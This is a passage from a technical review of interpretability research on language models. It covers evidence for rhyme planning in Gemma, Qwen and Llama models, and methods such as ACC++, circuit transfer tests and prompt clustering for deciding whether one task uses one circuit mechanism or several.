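Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which was trained further to follow requests. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features passed both tests at any point in the line. The researchers also examined the circuit for the word "habit", which had about 26,000 features. Some responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the researchers' working hypothesis is that the model improvised.

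The Gemma-2-2B result shows that a model can complete the same couplet without a detectable plan. But one couplet is weak evidence about how Gemma-2-2B usually writes poetry, because a model that planned half of its couplets would still show no plan in half of single-couplet tests.

The detector could also have missed a looser plan. A model might represent the sound of the rhyme early and select the word later. Features for a sound may promote word fragments rather than "habit" itself, and would then fail the first test.

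The programming tasks give a larger sample. They come from MBPP, a benchmark of 974 short Python problems. The instruction-tuned model solved 120 of them, and Nainani and colleagues analysed the first 60 it solved.

| Label | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Planning | 13 |
| Improvisation | 11 |
| Neither of these labels | 36 |

Planning accounts for 54% of the 24 labelled tasks but only 22% of all 60. If every unlabelled task involved planning, the share of all 60 would be 82%. The detector therefore leaves a wide range for the prevalence of planning, even for these 60 tasks. Task-level labels also don't show how much of each program the model planned, because the model switched between planning and improvisation within a single program, sometimes from one token to the next.

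Using only solved tasks leaves out failed plans, which did occur in the base model (the version before instruction tuning). It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On one task it failed, it was planning towards both the correct "2" in a formula and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

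### Steering rhymes in 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much broader conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their dataset has 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten rhyme families such as "-ight" and "-ake".

To move a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over 85 lines from each family and took the difference:

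$$s_{1 \to 2} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)$$

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and position where the vector worked best. They then sampled 50 second lines for each of 20 test prompts, for a total of 1,000 couplets per condition.

With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without it. The clear exceptions were two base models that rhymed poorly to begin with. Maar and colleagues also tested whether the second line leads up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. All the models returned to the original rhyme family more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with 1 billion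 parameters or more.

The steering result does not by itself show that the model plans its rhymes. The vector, applied at the last word of the first line, changes the model's representation of the word that the next line has to rhyme with. A model that did not plan, and used that representation only when it had to produce a rhyme, would also switch to the new rhyme.

The deletion test is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out improvisation. An improvising model might keep writing until a rhyming word happens to fit and then end the line, so its lines would also tend to stop where a rhyme is likely.

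The most convincing evidence is that steering the model towards a different rhyme also changes the words before it. In one couplet, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B had written "And stood for years, enduring" and was about to add "every trick". With steering towards "-ain", it favoured "sun and rain". The researchers then removed the steering and copied in only the steered activations of two attention heads. Across four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the change in the model's preference. The rhyme influences the preceding words here, but only over a short phrase near the end of the line.

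### Whether the Gemma results conflict

The two sets of results on Gemma models do not directly contradict each other, because they come from different models and different tests. The Gemma 2 model that Maar and colleagues analyse in detail has 9 billion parameters, while the one Nainani and colleagues studied has 2 billion. The steering experiments target a whole rhyme family, while the detector requires a plan for one particular word.

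The difference between planning for a rhyme family and planning for a specific word probably matters a lot. Maar and colleagues also tried to steer models towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than they got for rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. Gemma-2-2B could therefore pass their rhyme tests and still show no plan for "habit". Running both methods on the same few hundred couplets in Gemma-2-2B would show whether this happens.

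### How much depends on the definition

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether models use the newline, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced the activations at one token, in every layer, with those from the other first line in the pair, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with that line's last word. Each figure comes from 100 samples.

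| Model | Replacing the last word | Replacing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. No other model exceeded 7%. They conclude that the other models keep drawing on the rhyme word while writing the second line.

The measurements mostly agree, although this seems to contradict a universal mechanism. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the last word works in every model, and that steering at the newline has a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The disagreement is mainly over whether using the last word counts as planning.

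Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. A model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on couplets, using 985 generated first lines. In the larger models, they found features that activate when a line is about to end and cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line.

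Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another. The 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which they count as forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written under steering. With the steering still on, the model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original lines as after these. It should have done so more often after the steered lines if it had written them towards the new rhyme.

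Whether the Qwen models show backward planning depends heavily on the test. They mostly fail Hanna and Ameisen's test but pass the deletion test used by Maar and colleagues. The deletion test removes the first line, so only the wording of the second line can bring back the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen leave the steering on, and its strong push towards the new rhyme may hide a small contribution from the wording.

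### How much depends on the model and the prompts

Models also differ on the same test. Gemma-3-12B scored 0% and Gemma-3-27B scored 67%, a gap far too large to attribute to sampling, even with only five pairs of lines. Size alone does not explain the gap, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and scored 2%. Evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme at the newline therefore does not reliably indicate where other models represent planned rhymes.

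A detector that only reads information from activations would have missed this difference. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the newline. In every size of Gemma 3, these probes did better than probes at the first word of the second line. Yet replacing the newline activations had almost no effect in the three smaller models.

Evidence of planning also varies across prompts within a single model. Qwen-3 14B showed little backward planning in couplets, but Hanna and Ameisen found it in a simpler task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it can write "accountant". It usually chose correctly, and features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article.

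These planning features were about equally numerous whether the answer needed "a" or "an", but setting them to zero reduced the probability of the correct article only on the "an" prompts. This is probably because "a" is more common, so the model tends to write it without help from a plan. Amplifying random features did not improve the choice of article, so the planning features' effect is unlikely to be accidental. Counting every prompt with active planning features would therefore give similar frequencies for both articles, but counting only prompts where those features affect the choice would give a much higher frequency for "an".

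A small experiment by Maar and colleagues shows that a result from one prompt may not hold for similar prompts. They asked Gemma 3 27B questions such as how many keys remain if there were 7 and someone lost 4. The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases on the keys question, but in only 9.4% on average across questions with the answer 3. There were ten test questions for each answer. If the keys question was one of them, it accounts for almost the whole average, and steering hardly ever changed the verb on the other nine.

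## The case that one task uses several mechanisms

Some results, such as those on how Gemma 3 27B chooses between "is" and "are", hold for one prompt but fail on similar ones. The model may not handle all these prompts the same way, even though a person would put them under one task. Most circuit studies group prompts by task labels like this. If a model has several mechanisms for one task, a count based on the label combines them and doesn't show how often each is active. High faithfulness across the whole task doesn't rule out several mechanisms, because a circuit found from a mixture of two tasks can be faithful to both.

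### How ACC++ traces one prompt

For each token (the destination), an attention head assigns attention weights to that token and each earlier one (the sources). These weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each source. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, a method that traces what caused these weights. It needs only one run of the original model, without a transcoder or corrupted prompts.

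Before the weights, the head computes a score for each destination $d$ and source $s$:

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^{\top} u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top} x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the model's vectors at the two tokens, and the matrix $\Omega$ comes from the head's own parameters. The sum on the right splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. A pair adds to the score when the destination's vector points along $u_k$ and the source's along $v_k$. The tracing has four steps:

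1. **Choose an attention event.** This is one head putting a large weight on one source from one destination. The first events come from heads that directly affect the answer.
2. **Split the incoming signal.** The destination's vector is the sum of what all earlier components wrote there. ACC++ divides each component's output by direction, so every piece is what one component wrote along one $u_k$. Each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such directions.
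3. **Remove pieces until the attention falls.** ACC++ ranks the pieces by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients, and removes them from the top until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention. The same procedure finds the signals on the source side.
4. **Recurse.** Each signal comes from an earlier component. If that component is an attention head, ACC++ explains its attention in the same way, and continues until no events are left.

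The threshold is $2.5/d$ in the English-only experiments below and $1.5/d$ in the multilingual one, where $d$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. With 15 tokens, equal attention would give each token a weight of 0.067, and the English-only threshold is 0.167. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.60 on "Mary". If removing the top piece lowers this to 0.35 and removing the next lowers it to 0.12, the method stops because the weight is now below the threshold, and it records two signals. The method doesn't count a piece that raises every token's score equally, because that leaves the weights unchanged.

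ACC++ explains why a head attended to a token, which is not quite the same as explaining why the model gave its answer. Franco and colleagues tested the connection by removing the signals, which affected the model's answers much more than removing random ones. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write its signal, so it could miss differences that arise inside those blocks.

### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

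Franco and colleagues applied the method to IOI, where the model must name the recipient of a gift. They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The recipient comes first in one order, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", and the giver comes first in the other, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

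They traced every prompt the model answered correctly and recorded each circuit as a set of connections, along with the direction each connection used. They then measured the overlap between each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index and clustered the circuits by repeatedly merging the two groups that were most similar on average.

GPT-2 Small's circuits fell into two clean clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording, with little sign of grouping by name order. Gemma-2-2B's circuits did not cleanly follow either name order or wording. A rule for grouping prompts by their text would therefore have to differ between models.

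To see what separates GPT-2's two clusters, the researchers compared the most typical circuit from each. Both circuits include the same layer-9 head, which copies the recipient's name to the output, but the head receives different signals in each. When the giver comes first, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the layer-9 head uses this mark to find the name. When the recipient comes first, the same cue would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The signals that reach the head at the last token in the two circuits have a negative cosine similarity.

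The difference in signals is a direct measurement, but the descriptions are less certain because a language model wrote them from examples of text where each signal is strong. In a separate test on IOI signals, descriptions like these picked out the right examples better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

The apparent number of mechanisms also depends on how finely researchers describe the circuits. The clusters generally became less distinct when Franco and colleagues ignored the directions and compared only the connections, and less distinct again when they compared only the components. Researchers could reasonably conclude that GPT-2 has one IOI mechanism if they compare attention heads, but two if they compare signals.

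Pythia's clusters are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. The researchers compared typical circuits for two wordings, one with people "working at" a place and the other with people "commuting to" it. The circuits were highly similar, with mostly the same heads in the same roles. One difference was that the second wording contains an extra "to", and the model used an additional head to distinguish the two occurrences of "to". This looks more like one mechanism handling an extra word than two mechanisms.

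In mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts also used mostly the same components, with some differences. The circuits clustered first by name order and then, within each order, by language. They differed more between less closely related languages, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

### Templates whose circuits barely overlap

Wu and colleagues found a sharper division using a different method, CEAP. They used it to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, written in several templates (fixed sentence patterns with slots for the words that vary). The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 Small.

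Wu and colleagues conclude from this that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because nobody can test the endless ways people can express a task. In one example, they used a circuit found on one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

They are right that a circuit found on some templates may not work on the next one, but a few circuits could still cover an unlimited number of templates. Their own agreement templates formed only two groups, so a new template might well fall into one of them. Estimating prevalence also requires only a rule that works on the stated distribution of prompts, not a complete circuit, and that distribution can be limited to templates that someone has tested.

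Other results on the same task show more overlap between templates. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70M. Their circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") overlapped a lot with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"), and less with the one for simple sentences. So changing the template doesn't always produce a new circuit.

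Wu and colleagues also tested whether training a model with very few nonzero weights would make it use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in these sparse models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. For one of the two coding tasks tested, the increase across templates was comparable to the increase across unrelated tasks. The extra overlap could therefore come from components that do several unrelated jobs.

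They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, which reverses the usual definition. This would work well for counting, but they add that nobody yet has a principled way to tell which templates engage the same circuit.

### Testing a circuit on other versions of the task

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing, so low overlap is only indirect evidence of different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues instead checked whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and sequence completion. The versions differ in complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive) or the kind of word used (names or letters).

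They found and tested a circuit for each version in the same way as in their mixture experiment. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of version $i$'s circuit on version $j$'s prompts, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Rai and colleagues compared the borrowed circuit with the one made for the test prompts. The transfer fails if the borrowed circuit falls short by more than a noise limit, which they estimated by resampling those prompts. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B).

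| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways, so a circuit found on one version of a task often fails to explain another. The largest gap that Rai and colleagues highlight comes from entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, on prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes and ask about one of them. On questions about the eighth object, the circuit made for those questions had a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit made for questions about the first object had 0.27. (The paper's main text describes this as a fall in the first-object circuit's own score, but its full results put that circuit at 0.80 on its own questions.)

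The transfer succeeded in the other direction. The eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first object, higher than the circuit made for those questions. This one-way result could mean that one circuit contains all the necessary parts of the other, or that two different mechanisms share some parts.

GPT-2's circuits for the two name orders in IOI also transfer well in only one direction. On recipient-first prompts, the giver-first circuit scored 0.55, close to the recipient-first circuit's 0.59. On giver-first prompts, the recipient-first circuit scored only 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the giver-first circuit. ACC++ separates these prompts into two clean clusters, yet the giver-first circuit alone explains both kinds about as well as a separate circuit for each.

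Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that fail both ways as their strongest evidence for distinct mechanisms. Three of the seven come from replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X", which broke the transfer both ways in all three models. The same result in three separately trained models is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the other pairs only narrowly failed. For the fourth and eighth objects in Qwen2.5-7B, the shortfall was 0.30 in one direction but only 0.059 in the other, just above the limit of 0.053.

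There are three reasons not to read the totals as a measure of how often tasks contain several mechanisms:

- Entity-binding prompts that differ only in the length of the list or the position of the object make up 98 of the 136 pairs. These comparisons reuse the same few circuits many times.
- The noise limit covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits from two halves of the same version had a Jaccard index of only 0.58. The median for pairs that failed both ways was 0.45, which is lower but not dramatically so.
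- A failure can be tiny. In addition, no borrowed circuit scored more than about 0.03 below the one made for those prompts, but two of the five pairs still count as one-way because the noise limits there are so small.

Entity binding also shows that it can be hard to tell where one mechanism ends. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions had Jaccard indices of 0.60 to 0.76. The overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions, and transfer weakened in the same way. If the circuit changes gradually along the list, researchers partly choose where to draw any boundary between "the first-object mechanism" and "the eighth-object mechanism".

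### Clustering prompts before finding circuits

Rai and colleagues propose to group the prompts by what happens inside the model and only then look for circuits. Their version of this has five steps:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each prompt's pattern of marked edges into 20 numbers.
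4. Sort the prompts into $K$ clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
5. Find one circuit for each cluster in the usual way.

Someone has to choose $K$. For mixtures of different tasks, the researchers used the gap statistic, which compares the clusters with those that would appear in random data. Let $W_K$ be the total spread within the $K$ clusters, and let $W_K^{*}$ be the same quantity for points scattered at random over the same range. Then

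$$\text{Gap}(K) = \text{average}(\log W_K^{*}) - \log W_K$$

A large gap means the clusters are much tighter than expected by chance. The rule picks the smallest $K$ for which adding another cluster would not raise the gap by more than its standard error.

On mixtures of tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task, although the clustering algorithm wasn't given the task labels. But the algorithm also produced more clusters than there were tasks. It split GPT-2's mixture of IOI and sequence completion into seven clusters, three of them for sequence completion. The circuits from those three were all highly faithful on sequence-completion prompts in general, so they probably don't represent three different mechanisms.

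Within a single task, the gap statistic typically gave about ten clusters for sets of prompts that contained only two or three versions. Rai and colleagues therefore set $K$ to the number of versions, which they already knew. Their within-task results show what the clustering can recover when $K$ is correct, but a researcher with unlabelled prompts would not know the correct $K$.

With that help, the clusters kept the two versions mostly apart in all seven pairs that fail to transfer in either direction. The resulting circuits differed clearly between the versions in four of those pairs, compared with two for random clusters of the same sizes. For the other 129 pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random clusters, so the method finds large differences but gives little information about subtle ones.

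Clusters can also reflect how a prompt is written. In Llama-3.1-8B, the algorithm perfectly separated sums in symbols ("10 + 50 =") from sums in words ("What is the addition of 20 and 40?"). The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.35, lower than most pairs in which each circuit failed on the other's prompts. But when tested on the other's prompts, each of these circuits came within about 0.03 of the other's faithfulness, so the separation is weak evidence that the model adds in two different ways.

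Clustering text before looking for circuits goes back at least to 2024, when Marks and colleagues clustered passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, using Pythia-70M's activations, its gradients or both. They then found a circuit of SAE features for each of thousands of clusters, without having to name a task in advance.

Their examples show the opposite error, in which clusters that each seemed at first to represent a single mechanism contain several. In one cluster, the model continues a sequence, for example by predicting "4" after an earlier "A3" and a new "A". Some features in its circuit handle succession in general, while others detect the specific pattern and copy the "3". In another cluster, the model predicts the word "to". One feature promotes it after words that can take an infinitive, and another promotes it after the object of a verb or preposition.

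### Cluster sizes as prevalence estimates

If each cluster did correspond to one mechanism, its size would give a prevalence directly. With $n_k$ of $N$ prompts in cluster $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Rai and colleagues don't use their clusters to estimate how often a mechanism is active, and their prompts would not suit that purpose. In one GPT-2 test, all 99 of the IOI prompts with three people formed their own cluster. This cluster made up a third of the set because the researchers included equal numbers of three prompt versions. A useful estimate would need prompts drawn at random from the distribution of interest.

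The estimate also depends heavily on the number of clusters, $K$. For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, four variants of the clustering procedure produced 7, 6, 5 and 3 clusters. Suppose 1,000 prompts fall into clusters of 500, 300 and 200. If the model uses the same mechanism for the last two, that mechanism's prevalence is 50%, and reporting two mechanisms at 30% and 20% would be wrong.

The transfer test can correct this by merging clusters whose circuits work on each other's prompts and adding up their sizes. It would have merged the three sequence-completion clusters in GPT-2. However, it is unclear whether to merge clusters when transfer works in only one direction, which was the most common result in the 136 pairs. The results can also be inconsistent when circuits change gradually, because the first cluster may match the second and the second may match the third without the first matching the third.

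Clustering also puts each prompt in exactly one group, so it can't estimate separate prevalences for mechanisms that run in parallel on the same prompt, as they do on the Dallas question.

Applying the clusters to new prompts requires a rule for assigning each prompt to a cluster, which Rai and colleagues leave as an open problem. Assigning each prompt to the nearest cluster centre would be simple, but it would always find a match, even if the model used none of the known mechanisms. Before counting a mechanism as active, a detector would need to check that the prompt is within a maximum distance of the cluster centre, or that the cluster's circuit is faithful on that prompt.

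## The case that different circuits can be one mechanism

If a model has several routes that do the same job, a circuit search may pick one for one set of prompts and another for the next. Treating each cluster of circuits as a separate mechanism would then count one mechanism several times, because it assumes that circuits with different edges compute different things.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They use the term "phantom specialization" for the error of thinking that circuits specialise in different inputs when they do the same work.

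### Copying rare and common words

Their main task is pure copying. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers could vary the words between prompts without changing the task.

They sorted words by how often each occurs in the models' training text and drew all the words in a prompt from one frequency band. Each of the four bands had 703 lowercase words, with word lengths matched across bands. Words in the middle of the rarest band occurred about 2.4 times per million tokens, and those in the middle of the most common band occurred 100 times. A control condition mixed the bands in proportion to each word's frequency.

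They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted a circuit three times for each model and condition, using fresh prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
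| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, circuits found on different word-frequency bands share little more than a third of their combined edges, but circuits found on different prompts from the same band differ almost as much. Comparing only one circuit per band would therefore make the model seem to copy rare and common words in different ways. Changing the band adds a statistically reliable but very small difference in every model, and the circuits work nearly as well on other bands as on their own.

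Circuits transfer better in one direction than the other, which can't be seen from the averages. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, slightly better than the circuits extracted from those bands. Circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones, about 11 points below the circuits extracted from those. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits keep more edges and include most of those in the common-word circuits. That is plausible, but the 11-point shortfall still means the circuits in this model are not fully interchangeable.

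### The edges that the circuits share

Bayat Makou and colleagues then sorted edges by how many of the five conditions' circuits contain them. The edges found in all five recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. In the four larger models, using the edges found in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. So the circuits do have a shared core, but only if "shared" means common to most of them.

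The strict core contains most of the attention heads that researchers associate with copying. Some of these heads record, at each token, which token came before it. Others use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. By contrast, only 1% to 2% of the edges that appeared in just one condition were in all three extractions for that condition.

Another test added a band's remaining edges to the strict core. If $\Delta_b$ is the gain in accuracy on the band $b$ that supplied the edges, and $\overline{\Delta}_{b \to b'}$ is the average gain on the other conditions, the transfer efficiency is

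$$TE(b) = \frac{\overline{\Delta}_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}$$

An efficiency of 100% means that the edges help every condition equally. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges added 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The same number of random edges added one point. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70M.

This result is probably weaker than it looks. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as unique to one condition, but the test seems to have added every edge in the band's circuit outside the strict core. In every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the gap between the strict core and the full circuit, and the researchers attribute nearly all of that gap to edges shared by three or more conditions. Many of the added edges also belong to the other bands' circuits, so they would help there too. The whole-circuit accuracies in the table do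 not have this problem.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

A researcher testing a circuit has to choose which edges (connections between components) to leave intact. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If the search selected three of a head's 200 outgoing edges, an edge-level test keeps those three and a source-level test keeps all 200.

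For the strict core in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap was 22 points in Pythia-70M. If a detector marked a mechanism as active whenever its circuit alone gave the right answer, the same set of edges in Pythia-1.4B would give a prevalence of about 12% with edge-level evaluation and about 97% with source-level evaluation.

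Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies evaluate whole components, which makes incomplete circuits look faithful and hides differences between them. This criticism does not apply to the 136-pair transfer test by Rai and colleagues, who disabled every edge outside the circuit.

### Swapping internal states between prompts

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a stricter test. The patch has to make the model give the answer to the donor prompt, which supplied the activation, not just change the model's answer.

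Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the model's vector at the final token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that supplied the vector at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Swaps within a band did no better, differing by at most 0.4 points. The swaps never worked in the first three layers, so the method does not guarantee success.

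These success rates come from the best layer for each model, which was the last layer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and close to the last in the others. By then the vector at the final token probably encodes the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model had worked out the answer differently for rare and common words. The swap's success is good evidence that the model represents the answer in the same format across bands, but much weaker evidence that it computes the answer in the same way.

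The researchers did find one difference, which they cannot explain. The model's prediction, read layer by layer, settled on the final answer about 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. Most people would call this the same mechanism running later, but a rule that identifies mechanisms by their layers might count it as a different one.

### Whether the tests could have found two mechanisms

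Failing to find different mechanisms means little if the tests could not have detected them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads impaired only copying, and disabling MLP blocks impaired only recall from the table.

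On these six models, the same procedure gave a mean Jaccard index of 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The extra edges for one rule did not help on the other (transfer efficiency −0.06). The tests can therefore detect a clean split between attention heads and MLP blocks, but they might miss a subtler difference, such as one head receiving two kinds of signal.

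The researchers repeated the main analyses on subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which the model should continue with "are". This produced another 75 circuits. Across the three bands they could match for word length, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did reliably better on their own band, by 1.9 points. The rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the one-way pattern reversed in four of the five models, which supports the explanation based on size. The replication did not include interchange interventions or source-level evaluation.

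The copying experiment could also miss small effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These limits are approximate because the calculation treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they share circuits. The experiment found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute these to the way they disabled edges, because the advantage vanished when they set the disabled edges to zero. But this harsher method also reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to almost nothing, which left little to compare.

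The transfer test cannot show whether two bands use the same edge at different token positions, because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions at once. A separate check based on attribution scores did find small, reliable differences of this kind. The study also did not examine features inside a component, so it cannot rule out that the same head carries different features for rare and common words.

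Averaging also limits these results, because the researchers extracted each circuit from 64 to 256 prompts. If every band mixed the same two mechanisms, the circuits would still transfer well, just as the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding worked on both tasks. The results are therefore good evidence against a large division by word frequency, but they don't rule out a division by something else.

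### Why one task can have many circuits

Redundancy explains part of the variation. Suppose two paths can each produce the right answer without the other. A search that removes edges one at a time, starting with the first path, will remove that path because the answer stays right without it. The second path is now essential, so the search keeps it. With a different testing order, or slightly different prompts, the search could keep the first path instead.

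Bayat Makou and colleagues found signs that the edges that differ between conditions are mostly borderline choices. They ranked the same edges with EAP-IG, using a cut-off that would give a circuit the same size as ACDC's. Of the edges unique to one condition, 59% to 84% fell outside the cut-off, compared with 20% to 32% of those common to all five.

A second explanation is that components add their outputs together. Suppose ten edges each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the model needs a score of 5. Any five edges are enough, so there are 252 equally small circuits, and some pairs of them have no edge in common. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. If edges' contributions add up roughly linearly, a large model has so many possible subsets of edges that some very different ones must produce nearly the same total.

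They also found such circuits in GPT-2 with a search that penalised reusing edges from an earlier result. Two circuits for IOI, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, though two random sets of those sizes would share even fewer, about 46. Across 20 searches without the penalty, 6,560 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in all of them.

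Chen and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. A search that can switch tens of thousands of edges on or off may assemble a circuit that works in isolation but does not reflect how the full model reaches its answer. When they used another search method, the lowest overlap between circuits rose from 0.06 for circuits that only had to pick the right name to 0.34 for circuits that had to match all of the model's next-token probabilities, so some of the variety comes from using an undemanding test.

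The general problem is non-identifiability, meaning that the available evidence fits several explanations equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests for one network. In their later work on bootstrapped circuits, Méloux and colleagues argue that non-identifiability shows up in practice as high variance. More prompts would reduce sampling error but would not single out one of several equally good circuits as correct.

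### Where the two sides disagree

Chen et al. and Bayat Makou et al. both report that circuits with little overlap perform equally well. Chen et al. describe this as many mechanisms, while Bayat Makou et al. describe it as one. They disagree about what "mechanism" means, so further measurements of overlap or accuracy would not resolve the disagreement.

The conflict with the ACC++ clusters is different because Franco and colleagues changed the order of the names and the wording of the sentence, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words in a fixed pattern. A model could easily use one mechanism for both rare and common words but two for different sentence structures.

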